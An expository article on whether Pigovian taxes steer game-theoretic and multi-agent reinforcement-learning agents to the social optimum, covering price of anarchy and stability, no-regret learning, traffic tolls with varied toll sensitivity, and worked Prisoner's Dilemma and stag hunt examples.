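# Do Pigovian taxes lead learning agents to the social optimum? What has been proved

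## What a Pigovian tax is and what a guarantee about it can say

A Pigovian tax is a charge on an action equal to the harm it does to others. If the action benefits others, the charge is negative, which makes it a subsidy. Fuel duties and carbon taxes are rough real-world versions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own reward. Some researchers now add a Pigovian tax to every agent's reward, hoping that agents which pursue only their own taxed rewards will then maximise the total reward. Economists and computer scientists have proved many theorems relevant to whether this works, but the theorems differ in strength, and a reader can easily mistake a weak one for a strong one.

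### Pigou's idea

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou compared two measures of what an extra unit of investment yields. The marginal private net product is the investor's share, and the marginal social net product is the total yield, including benefits and harms to other people. People acting in their own interest move resources between uses until the marginal private net products are equal, which maximizes national income only if private and social products are the same. The two often differ. Smoke from a factory dirties buildings across a town, a landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbouring farm, and a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll.

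A better contract cannot fix such cases, because the harm or benefit falls on people outside the contract. Pigou's remedy was for the state to use "bounties and taxes". In the contents pages of the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he already listed this remedy and added that direct coercion is sometimes necessary. In the later text he gave the example of town planning, where many people's decisions affect one another in complex ways and a bounty may not be enough unless some authority also controls what they build. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale in games, where the harm that one agent does usually depends on what all the others are doing, so the correct tax is seldom a single number.

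### Games, welfare and the taxed reward

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a reward for each agent that depends on everyone's actions. Here $a$ is the joint action, $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $r_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s reward. Social welfare is the sum of the untaxed rewards, $W(a)=\sum_i r_i(a)$. Much of the literature uses costs instead of rewards, and defines social cost as the sum of the untaxed costs.

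The externality of an action is its effect on the rewards of all the other agents, with the agent's own reward left out. An effect needs a point of comparison, so fix a baseline action $b_i$ for each agent, such as cooperating or staying out of the game. The harm that agent $i$ does by playing $a_i$ is then

$$h_i(a)=\sum_{j\neq i}\big[\,r_j(b_i,a_{-i})-r_j(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big],$$

and its taxed reward is its own reward minus this harm, $r_i(a)-h_i(a)$. The taxed game is the game that the agents face with these new rewards. Where actions lie on a continuous scale, such as a quantity of output, derivatives replace the differences. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, define the externality as the marginal cost of an action to the whole system minus its marginal cost to the agent itself. When the system's cost is the sum of the individual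 costs, what remains is the marginal cost to everyone else.

### A taxed Prisoner's Dilemma

Two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. If both defect, each earns 1.

| Joint action | Untaxed rewards | Social welfare | Taxes | Taxed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
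| One defects, the other cooperates | 5 and 0 | 5 | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 and 4 | −3 and −3 |

Without a tax, defection is a dominant action, meaning that it earns an agent more whatever the other agent does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both agents therefore defect, and welfare is 2 instead of the 6 they would reach by cooperating.

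If the baseline is now cooperation, defecting against a cooperator does a harm of 3, because it lowers the other agent's reward from 3 to 0. Defecting against a defector does a harm of 4, because it lowers the other agent's reward from 5 to 1. A defector taxed for these harms nets 5 − 3 = 2 against a cooperator, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and 1 − 4 = −3 against another defector, less than the 0 it would get by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and when both agents cooperate, neither pays any tax.

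Under the tax, switching from defection to cooperation raises an agent's taxed reward by 1 if the other agent cooperates and by 3 if the other defects. Social welfare rises by the same amounts, from 5 to 6 and from 2 to 5. A Pigovian tax is meant to make an agent's private gain match the social gain in size as well as sign.

The match depends on leaving the agent's own reward out of the externality, and not every paper does this. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), in which a central program learns the taxes, measures the externality as the loss in total welfare when one agent departs from the optimal joint action. In the table that loss is only 1, because the defector's gain of 2 offsets part of the other agent's loss of 3. A tax of 1 would leave the defector with 4, which is more than the 3 it gets by cooperating, so it would keep defecting.

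### Equilibrium and learning

Most games have no dominant actions, so an agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Agents may also randomise their choices, independently of one another. The only Nash equilibrium of the untaxed dilemma is mutual defection, and the tax changes it to mutual cooperation. The definition does not explain how agents would reach an equilibrium.

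Learning theory studies agents that play the same game many times and adjust their actions. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the total reward its best single action would have earned over those rounds, minus the total reward it did earn. A no-regret learner has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so in the long run its average reward matches or exceeds that of its best fixed action. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard result that efficient algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

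When every agent is a no-regret learner, the long-run record of joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions that no agent would leave for any single fixed action $a_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[r_i(a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

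Suppose a device draws a joint action at random. Each agent knows the odds and must decide, before the draw, whether to follow the device or commit to one action of its own. If the device draws from a Nash equilibrium, no agent expects to gain by committing while the others follow the device. The same is true of many distributions that are not Nash equilibria, because the agents' actions may be correlated.

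In the taxed dilemma, each time an agent defects, it earns at least 1 less than it would have earned by cooperating in that round. Its regret therefore grows by at least 1 with every defection, so a no-regret learner can defect in only a vanishing share of rounds. In this game, knowing that the tax makes cooperation dominant is enough to predict what no-regret learners do. In richer games, the tax's effect on incentives and its effect on learners' behavior are separate questions, and the literature contains four different kinds of claim about them.

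### Four kinds of guarantee

The weakest claim is that the social optimum is an equilibrium of the taxed game, so if the agents reach it, none of them has a reason to leave. The price of stability is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, and a value of 1 means that some equilibrium is optimal. For games with rewards, it is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium, so 1 is still ideal and larger values are worse.

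That leaves open which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two agents each choose between two standards. Each earns 2 if they agree on the better standard, 1 if they agree on the worse one, and 0 if they disagree. Agreement on the better standard is an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare, 4, so the price of stability is 1. Agreement on the worse standard is also an equilibrium, with welfare 2, because an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. If each agent earned 200 from agreeing on the better standard, the optimum would still be an equilibrium, but its welfare would be 200 times that of the worse equilibrium.

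A proof that every equilibrium is optimal removes this worry. The corresponding measure is the price of anarchy, which is defined like the price of stability but uses the worst equilibrium instead of the best. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024) presents the two measures together. A price of anarchy of 1 implies a price of stability of 1, because a game with finitely many agents and actions always has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise. The converse is false, since the game of standards has a price of stability of 1 but not a price of anarchy of 1.

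Some papers obtain the stronger claim, that every equilibrium is optimal, by assuming that the taxed game has only one equilibrium. The claim is then equivalent to the weaker one, that the optimum is an equilibrium. Maheshwari and colleagues assume a unique equilibrium for every setting of the payments, and their result that the fixed points of their scheme are socially optimal depends heavily on this assumption. A reader applying such a theorem needs to check whether the game satisfies the assumption.

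The price of anarchy also depends on which equilibria one counts. In the game of standards with rewards of 2 and 1, it is 2 if agents never randomise. In another equilibrium, each agent picks the better standard with probability 1/3 and expects a reward of 2/3, so welfare is 4/3 and the price of anarchy is 3. Because the price of anarchy is calculated from the worst equilibrium, counting more equilibria can raise it but cannot lower it. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) makes this point about moving from Nash to coarse correlated equilibria. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) observes that a bound on all coarse correlated equilibria also covers the Nash equilibria.

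Where full optimality cannot be achieved, a theorem may still show that every equilibrium is within a known factor of the optimum. This guarantee is weaker than a price of anarchy of 1, and it neither implies nor follows from the claim that the optimum is an equilibrium. The untaxed Prisoner's Dilemma has a price of anarchy of 3, although its optimum is not an equilibrium. The game of standards always has an optimal equilibrium, but its price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large.

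The usual proof runs through a smoothness inequality. Let $c_i$ be agent $i$'s cost, $C$ the social cost and $a^*$ the optimal joint action. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\mu<1$, if for every joint action $a$

$$\sum_i c_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\;\le\;\lambda\,C(a^*)+\mu\,C(a).$$

The left-hand side sums each agent's cost when it alone switches to its part of the optimum. At an equilibrium no such switch lowers an agent's cost, so $C(a)$ is at most this sum, and hence at most $\lambda C(a^*)+\mu C(a)$. Rearranging gives $C(a)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}C(a^*)$. The same factor holds on average for coarse correlated equilibria, because the argument uses only switches to a fixed action, and at a coarse correlated equilibrium no such switch lowers an agent's expected cost.

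A factor of this kind should be interpreted with some caution, because it depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward in the untaxed dilemma changes no agent's behavior, but it lowers the price of anarchy from 6/2 = 3 to 26/22, about 1.2. Shifts in the opposite direction can make the ratio arbitrarily large, and Piliouras and colleagues prove that this happens even in two-agent games in which every cost stays positive. A price of anarchy of 1 doesn't have this problem, because if every equilibrium is optimal, every equilibrium remains optimal after any shift.

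A welfare bound that holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium also holds for the long-run average welfare of no-regret learners, but a bound proved only for Nash equilibria might not. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* gives the example of a first-price auction for a single item in which every bidder knows what the item is worth to the others. The only Nash equilibrium is optimal, but there may be coarse correlated equilibria with lower welfare. Learning algorithms can reach coarse correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms that converge to ones made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are actions that earn less than some alternative whatever the others do.

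Learners can also do better than the equilibrium bound. In congestion games, where agents share resources such as roads that slow down with use, the same paper finds that the equilibria with the worst ratios are unstable, and that typical learning dynamics reach them only from a negligible set of starting points. A result about learners therefore has to specify the learning rule and whether it concerns the average over time or the play at the end, since the average can converge even if the agents' behaviour never settles.

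### Leaving tax payments out of welfare

All of these measures count only untaxed rewards or costs, even though the agents respond to taxed ones. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) follows the same convention for agents that give weight to the costs of others. The modified costs determine the equilibria, which are then judged by the original social cost.

Tax payments cancel out in the social total because what one agent pays, someone else receives. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, point out that this holds only if the collector can return the revenue to the users, for instance as an equal refund to each. If refunds are impractical, or if the "tax" is a delay that can't be refunded, the tax is a real loss to the users.

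Their example is a small road network with one unit of traffic. Without taxes, all drivers take the same route, and each needs 2 units of time. Charging each driver for the extra delay it causes the others splits the traffic over two routes and cuts the travel time to 3/2, the minimum. But each driver also pays a tax worth 1/2, so unless the money is returned, the drivers are no better off than before. A tax of 1/2 on one connecting road produces the same split, and no one pays it because no one uses that road. Cole and colleagues prove that charging drivers for the delay they cause others never reduces the combined burden of delay and tax in any network whose delays grow linearly with traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) notes that the combined burden can be as much as twice the delay alone.

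Money that comes from outside the group raises the opposite problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a sponsor could pay cooperators instead of taxing defectors, giving 3 to an agent that cooperates with a cooperator and 4 to one that cooperates with a defector. The incentives are the same as under the tax, and both agents cooperate, but the sponsor pays 6 every round to raise welfare by 4, from 2 to 6. If the sponsor counts as a member of the group, its payments cancel against what the agents receive. If it is an outsider with a budget, a theorem that the outcome is optimal does not show whether the scheme is worth the money. This problem does not arise in a simulated training run, because the tax is a number that the designer adds to a reward signal and no one loses money, but it returns if the trained agents later trade with real money.

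### Games that unfold over time

In a Markov game, unlike the games so far, actions in one round can change the conditions of later rounds. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agents choose a joint action $a$, each agent $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing its action based on what it observes, and tries to maximize its expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Social welfare is the sum of these discounted totals over all agents. The continuation value of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards under a given joint policy. One agent can now harm another without changing the other's current reward, for example by catching so many fish today that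 everyone's catch is smaller next year.

Multi-agent learning researchers took up Pigou's idea in this setting. One established way to make agents cooperate is to train them all on a shared team reward, but Hua and colleagues object that this scales poorly to large populations and does not suit agents with their own interests. If each agent instead learns from its own reward, the agents often end up in outcomes like mutual defection. A tax is a compromise between the two. Each agent keeps its own learning algorithm and still learns from its own reward, and the designer changes only the amount of that reward.

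Single-agent learning theory does not guarantee that this works. Under that theory, an agent can treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct while the others hold their policies fixed, but fails when all of them are learning at once.

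## Very large populations: when every taxed equilibrium is optimal

The strongest guarantee is that every equilibrium of the taxed game is optimal. It holds for a class of one-round games in which agents share resources that become slower or more expensive with use. The main condition is that no single agent noticeably affects the others. Road traffic is the standard example, and most of the theory uses traffic terms.

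In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. The game is nonatomic if each agent is negligibly small, so that the population can divide like a fluid, and atomic if the number of agents is finite. Let the load $u_f$ be the share of the population that uses resource $f$, and let $c_f(u_f)$ be the cost of $f$ to each of its users. An agent's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it uses, and the social cost adds this up over the population:

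$$C(u)=\sum_f u_f\,c_f(u_f).$$

Since one agent's move changes no load, each agent just compares the current costs of its options. At a Nash equilibrium, which traffic researchers call a Wardrop equilibrium, every option in use costs its users no more than any other option open to them. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) sets out the general version, in which groups of agents may have different options, as drivers with different destinations do.

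### Pigou's two roads

The usual illustration, called Pigou's example, has two roads between the same two towns. In the version in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003), a wide road always takes 1 hour, and a narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it. The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is on the wide one, so at equilibrium all drivers take the narrow road and each needs 1 hour.

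The social cost is $x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1$, which is lowest at $x=1/2$. Half the drivers then take half an hour and the other half take an hour, for an average of 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is 4/3.

An extra driver on the narrow road delays each of the others there. In general, this harm equals $u\,c'(u)$, the load multiplied by the rate at which the cost rises with load, and the marginal-cost toll charges drivers that amount. Here the toll is $x$, so a driver on the narrow road faces a delay of $x$ plus a toll of $x$. The two roads are equally attractive when $2x=1$, which is the optimal split.

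The toll helps more when the cost curve is steeper. If the narrow road takes $x^d$ hours, everyone still uses it without a toll and the social cost is still 1, but the optimal cost falls towards zero as $d$ grows, so the price of anarchy grows without bound. It is about 2.15 for $d=4$, a shape traffic engineers often use. The toll, now $d\,x^d$, restores the optimum for every $d$.

### Why the toll works on every network

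In the 1950s, Martin Beckmann and colleagues proved that the same toll works on every network. The proof relies on a potential function, a single function whose change equals the gain or loss of whichever agent changes its action. For a nonatomic congestion game it is

$$\Phi(u)=\sum_f\int_0^{u_f}c_f(v)\,dv.$$

Suppose a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of the agents moves from one option to another. The derivative of each integral is the current cost of that resource, so $\Phi$ changes by $\varepsilon$ times the difference in cost (new option minus old). If an option in use cost more than an alternative, moving a few of its users to the alternative would lower $\Phi$. Any joint choice that minimises $\Phi$ is therefore an equilibrium.

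The converse requires costs that never fall as load rises. Each integral is then convex, meaning its slope never decreases, so their sum $\Phi$ is convex too. At an equilibrium, no small move lowers $\Phi$ to first order. Because $\Phi$ is convex, any such point is a global minimum. The equilibria are therefore exactly the minimisers of $\Phi$.

Now add the toll. The taxed cost $c_f(v)+v\,c_f'(v)$ is the derivative of $v\,c_f(v)$, so the potential of the taxed game is

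$$\sum_f\int_0^{u_f}\big[c_f(v)+v\,c_f'(v)\big]\,dv=\sum_f u_f\,c_f(u_f)=C(u).$$

With the toll, the potential equals the social cost. If taxed costs never fall as load rises, the previous step applies to the taxed game, so its equilibria are exactly the joint choices with the lowest social cost. On Pigou's roads, the untaxed potential $x^2/2+1-x$ is lowest at $x=1$, and the taxed potential $x^2+1-x$ is lowest at $x=1/2$.

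The price of anarchy is therefore 1. A taxed game can have several equilibria with different loads, but all of them have the same social cost. If agents keep switching to lower-cost options, the social cost falls, although this doesn't establish whether particular learning rules behave this way.

### What the proof assumes about agents and costs

The first step requires each agent to have a negligible effect on costs. An agent of noticeable size raises the cost of any road it joins, so it must compare the costs that would result from its move, and equilibria and minimisers are no longer equivalent. For finitely many agents and affine costs $au+b$, *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) gives a price of anarchy of 3 under the corresponding toll.

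The integrals also require the cost of a resource to depend only on its total load. Lazar and Pedarsani (2020), in *Optimal Tolling for Multitype Mixed Autonomous Traffic Networks*, study roads shared by vehicles that add different amounts to congestion, such as ordinary cars and autonomous ones that can drive closer together. If loads $x$ and $y$ of the two types cause a delay of $ax+by+k$, the social cost of the road is $(x+y)(ax+by+k)$. This function is convex only if $a=b$, so even marginal-cost tolls, which charge each vehicle for the exact delay it causes, can leave bad equilibria, as Lazar and Pedarsani prove. They construct tolls that minimise social cost on parallel roads, but these must differ by vehicle type. With one toll for all types, the equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by any factor.

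The formula $u\,c'(u)$ contains the slope of the cost curve, so the planner has to know how each road's delay responds to traffic, or learn it by experiment. The planner doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the network or the total amount of traffic. Once a road authority knows a road's delay curve, it could compute the toll from a traffic counter on that road alone.

### When harm levels off

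The last step of the proof required that taxed costs never fall as load increases, which is equivalent to the total cost $u\,c(u)$ of every resource being convex. Cost curves that bend upwards always satisfy this condition, and Cui and colleagues argue that many real cost curves do. The condition can fail when harm levels off, as in a lake so polluted that further waste does little extra damage.

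Suppose the narrow road takes $4x$ hours until a quarter of the drivers use it, and 1 hour at any heavier load. The other road always takes 1.6 hours. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road, because it never takes more than an hour. This is also the optimum, with a social cost of 1.

The marginal-cost toll on the narrow road is $4x$ below a load of one quarter and zero above it, where extra drivers cause no extra delay. Without the toll, the optimum is the only equilibrium. It remains an equilibrium with the toll, because when everyone is on the narrow road the toll is zero and nobody wants to leave. But the toll adds a worse equilibrium at $x=0.2$, with a social cost of 1.44. There the narrow road costs 0.8 hours of delay plus a toll of 0.8, or 1.6 in total, the same as the other road. This equilibrium is also stable, because a few extra drivers on the narrow road would push its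 taxed cost above 1.6 and some would leave again. Rounding off the corner in the cost curve leaves both equilibria in place.

When total cost is not convex, the social cost is still the potential of the taxed game, but the equilibria include every point that no small move improves to first order. Some of these points can be only local minima, and others can fail to be minima at all. The global minimum is still an equilibrium, so at least one equilibrium is optimal, but not necessarily all of them.

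A fixed toll can restore the stronger guarantee. The planner calculates $u\,c'(u)$ at the optimal load and charges that amount whatever the actual load is. The optimum is an equilibrium under these tolls because they equal the marginal-cost tolls at the optimal load. Adding a constant to a nondecreasing cost keeps it nondecreasing, so the equilibria are again the minimisers of a convex potential. If costs rise strictly with load, only one set of loads minimises that potential, and every equilibrium is optimal. In the example, the fixed toll is zero, and the bad equilibrium disappears. However, the planner must first find the optimum, which requires knowing the whole network and its traffic. When total cost is not convex, the search for the optimum can get stuck in a local minimum.

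### Agents who value money differently

So far we have assumed that every agent gives a unit of toll the same weight as a unit of delay. Someone who trains artificial agents can ensure this by including the tax directly in the reward, but human drivers differ in how much tolls matter to them. Let $s$ be an agent's sensitivity to tolls, so the agent minimises its delay plus $s$ times the toll. If everyone has the same known sensitivity, the planner can divide the toll by $s$ and the proof still holds.

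If the planner charges a toll of $x$ on Pigou's narrow road and everyone has sensitivity $s$, the roads are equally attractive when $x+sx=1$, or $x=1/(1+s)$. So 80% of drivers take the narrow road when $s=1/4$, and 20% do when $s=4$. The social cost is 0.84 in both cases, compared with 0.75 at the optimum. It is also 0.84 if 80% of drivers have $s=1/4$ and the rest have $s=4$, because the first group all take the narrow road and the second group all take the wide one.

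Early solutions charged people different tolls for the same road, which required the planner to know each driver's sensitivity. Cole and colleagues prove that one fixed toll per road is enough if all drivers travel between the same two points and all have some sensitivity to tolls. On Pigou's roads, the toll has to keep half the drivers off the narrow road, so it should make the median driver indifferent between the two roads. In the mixed population the median sensitivity is 1/4, and the right toll is 2, since $1/2+2/4=1$. The drivers with $s=4$ stay on the wide road, some of the others join them, and the social cost falls to 3/4. If more than half the drivers ignored tolls, no toll could bring the cost that low.

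The proof for larger networks uses a hypothetical planner who repeatedly adjusts the tolls. In the 2002 version of the paper, the planner adds $u_f/\hat u_f-1$ to the toll on each road, where $\hat u_f$ is the optimal load, and keeps the result between zero and a large cap. This raises tolls on roads with too much traffic and lowers them on roads with too little. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of tolls unchanged, and Cole and colleagues show that such tolls produce the optimal loads. The argument proves that the tolls exist but doesn't show how to find them. However, if there are finitely many sensitivities and all delay curves are convex, the planner can compute them from a set of linear inequalities.

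Cole and colleagues call tolls optimal if at least one equilibrium has the optimal loads, which is weaker than requiring this of every equilibrium. They also show that equilibrium loads are unique if there are finitely many sensitivities and delays rise strictly with load. The same tolls then make every equilibrium optimal.

*Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games* (Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, 2004) extends the existence result to drivers with many origins and destinations, and to resources whose costs depend on the load on other resources, such as wireless links that interfere with one another. The proof yields a linear program of manageable size for computing the tolls, and an upper bound on them that is exponential in the size of the network. The paper also gives an example of a more general congestion game in which tolls must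 be that large. *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, 2004) also covers many origins and destinations, and explicitly aims for every equilibrium the drivers reach to minimise total delay.

Fixed tolls require much more information than the marginal-cost formula does. The planner has to know the whole network, the amount of traffic and the distribution of drivers' sensitivities, though not the sensitivity of any particular driver. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) notes that if any of these is unknown, no fixed tolls can guarantee optimal routing.

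The difficulty partly depends on how one measures social cost. All these results are about minimising total delay, which counts every driver's hour equally. One could instead weight each driver's delay by the money that driver would pay to avoid it, which is closer to Pigou's own accounting. Fleischer and colleagues credit Dial with showing that marginal-cost tolls with the same weights induce the traffic pattern that minimises this weighted delay.

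### When the planner does not know the sensitivities

Brown and Marden (2017), in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, consider a planner who knows only that every sensitivity lies between $S_L$ and $S_U$. They study parallel roads with affine delays $au+b$, all of which carry some traffic before the planner introduces tolls. The planner charges $\kappa au$, the marginal-cost toll multiplied by a scale factor $\kappa$. Brown and Marden prove that the best scale factor is $\kappa=1/\sqrt{S_LS_U}$ and that the resulting price of anarchy is

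$$\frac43\left(1-\frac{\sqrt q}{(1+\sqrt q)^2}\right),\qquad q=\frac{S_L}{S_U}.$$

Pigou's roads show where the scale factor comes from. If everyone has sensitivity $s$, the share on the narrow road is $1/(1+\kappa s)$. This is too high when drivers are insensitive and too low when they are sensitive, and the two errors are equal when $\kappa S_L=1/(\kappa S_U)$. With sensitivities between 1/4 and 4, the best scale is 1, and the social cost at either extreme is the 0.84 found above, which is 1.12 times the optimum, exactly as the formula gives. Most of the proof shows that mixed populations can't do worse than ones where everyone has the same extreme sensitivity.

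Fixed tolls do worse when sensitivities are uncertain, even if the planner knows the network. Brown and Marden's *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games* proves a lower bound on the price of anarchy that any fixed toll can guarantee on the same class of networks. The table compares the two results.

| $S_L/S_U$ | Best scaled marginal-cost toll | Lower bound for any fixed toll |
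|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 1/16 | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 1/100 | 1.22 | 1.32 |

On these networks, a scaled marginal-cost toll always reduces total delay unless the untaxed equilibrium is already optimal. This guarantee requires every road to carry traffic before the toll is introduced. If the wide road took 3 hours instead of 1, all drivers would take the narrow road without a toll and need 1 hour, which is optimal. With a toll of $x$ and drivers of sensitivity 9, the share on the narrow road would fall to 0.3 and the average delay would rise to 2.19 hours. Brown and Marden (2016) warn in *Avoiding Perverse Incentives in Affine Congestion Games* that marginal-cost tolls can create perverse incentives when drivers value their time differently.

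A planner who can charge very high tolls can avoid most of the loss. In *Optimal Mechanisms*, Brown and Marden propose charging $\kappa\,[c(u)+u\,c'(u)]$ on every road, which is $\kappa$ times the marginal social cost. Dividing a driver's total cost by $1+\kappa s$, which does not affect the driver's choice, leaves

$$c(u)+\frac{\kappa s}{1+\kappa s}\,u\,c'(u).$$

As $\kappa$ grows, the fraction approaches 1 for every positive $s$, so all drivers increasingly behave as if they had a sensitivity of 1 and faced the ordinary marginal-cost toll. Brown and Marden prove that the price of anarchy approaches 1 on any network with convex delays, even though the planner knows neither the network nor the sensitivities. If all drivers have the same unknown sensitivity of at least $S_L$, the price of anarchy is at most $(1+\kappa S_L)/(\kappa S_L)$, which is 1.05 when $\kappa S_L=20$.

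In their simulations of 2,314 variations of a 13-road network, smaller tolls often brought equilibria close to the optimum. With $\kappa=0.5$, three quarters of the equilibria were within 1% of it. These are numerical results for one family of networks, and the theorem gives no general rate for mixed populations. A cap on tolls rules out full optimality. For parallel affine roads, Brown and Marden derive the best toll under any given cap. The price of anarchy under that toll falls as the cap rises but stays above 1.

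The argument for very high tolls also depends on everyone having to travel. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) studies agents who can stay at home. In one example, a single road has delay $x$ and the agents' valuations of the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a toll, half of the agents travel and welfare is 1/8. The ordinary marginal-cost toll reduces the share who travel to one third and raises welfare to its maximum of 1/6. The earlier proof still applies, because staying at home is another option with a constant cost. But if the planner charged Brown and Marden's toll with $\kappa=10$ to agents with a sensitivity of 1, only one in 22 would travel, and welfare would fall to about 0.04, about a third of its level without a toll.

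## A finite number of agents: the optimum becomes an equilibrium, but not the only one

The traffic results assume that no single driver affects anyone's travel time. Most multi-agent systems have between a handful and a few hundred agents, and each agent can affect the others' rewards. A Pigovian tax exists for every such game, whatever the shape of the rewards, but it provides only the weakest of the four kinds of guarantee, which is that the optimum is an equilibrium of the taxed game. Worse equilibria can also exist.

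### Why the optimum is an equilibrium

The marginal-contribution tax is the harm $h_i(a)$ defined at the start, measured against a baseline action $b_i$. Subtracting it from the agent's own reward gives

$$u_i(a)=r_i(a)-\sum_{j\neq i}\big[r_j(b_i,a_{-i})-r_j(a)\big]=W(a)-\sum_{j\neq i}r_j(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

The agent's own reward and the others' current rewards add up to social welfare $W$. The remaining sum does not contain $a_i$, so the agent cannot influence it. If agent $i$ switches to another action $a_i'$, then

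$$u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a)=W(a_i',a_{-i})-W(a).$$

Welfare is therefore a potential function of the taxed game. If a joint action has the highest possible welfare, no switch can raise welfare, so no agent can gain by switching. Every such joint action is a Nash equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

An equilibrium need not be optimal, however. If agents do not randomise, the equilibria are all the joint actions that no *single* agent can improve by switching alone, and two agents switching together may be able to improve some of these. Convexity ruled out such suboptimal equilibria in the traffic model, but general finite games have no equivalent property.

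### A stag hunt

Two agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. An agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing, and an agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The table shows the tax with two different baselines, and lists the stag hunter first when the agents choose differently.

| Joint action | Untaxed rewards | Social welfare | Taxed rewards, baseline stag | Taxed rewards, baseline hare |
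|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| One stag, one hare | 0 and 3 | 3 | 0 and −1 | 0 and 3 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

With stag as the baseline, an agent that hunts hare pays a tax of 4 if the other agent hunts stag, and nothing if the other also hunts hare. Both agents hunting hare is still an equilibrium under the tax, because an agent that switched to stag alone would lower welfare from 6 to 3, and its own after-tax payoff would fall by the same amount.

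The tax makes cooperation less risky. Without it, hunting stag is the better choice only if the other agent hunts stag with probability above 3/4. With it, the threshold falls to 3/8. But two agents that each expect the other to hunt hare will still hunt hare. The price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33, if agents never randomise. If they may, it is about 1.64, because both hunting stag with probability 3/8 is also an equilibrium, with welfare 4.875. As in the game of standards, the ratio grows without limit as the better outcome becomes more valuable, so no constant bounds it across all finite games.

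Adding agents does not always help. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, note that it is well documented that equilibria in large games tend to approach full efficiency under natural conditions. A large stag hunt need not meet those conditions. Suppose a stag hunter earns $4x$ when a share $x$ of the population hunts stag, and a hare hunter earns 3. The Pigovian subsidy raises the stag hunter's payoff to $8x$, which is still zero when everyone else hunts hare. Average welfare, $4x^2+3(1-x)$, curves upwards, so the game violates the convexity condition that the traffic proof relied on.

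### The choice of baseline

The two baselines in the table produce different rewards but the same incentives. Under either one, an agent loses 5 by leaving mutual stag and 3 by leaving mutual hare. In general, the planner can give agent $i$ the reward $W(a)-g_i(a_{-i})$ for any function $g_i$ of the other agents' actions, and the same proof applies.

Setting $g_i=0$ gives every agent the shared team reward. The tax therefore creates the same incentives as a team reward, including the same risk of settling on mutual hare.

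Setting $g_i=W(b_i,a_{-i})$ gives the difference reward, which multi-agent learning researchers associate with David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer:

$$D_i(a)=W(a)-W(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

This is the taxed reward minus $r_i(b_i,a_{-i})$, which agent $i$'s action does not affect. The two rewards are equal if the baseline action is to stay out of the game and an absent agent earns nothing. For a learner, the difference reward can be much less noisy than the team reward. If 100 robots collect separate items, one robot's team reward varies with the luck of the other 99, while its difference reward, measured against standing idle, is what it collected. But using the difference reward requires someone to calculate what welfare would have been had the agent done something else. A simulator may be able to rerun the step, but outside a simulator the planner has to estimate it.

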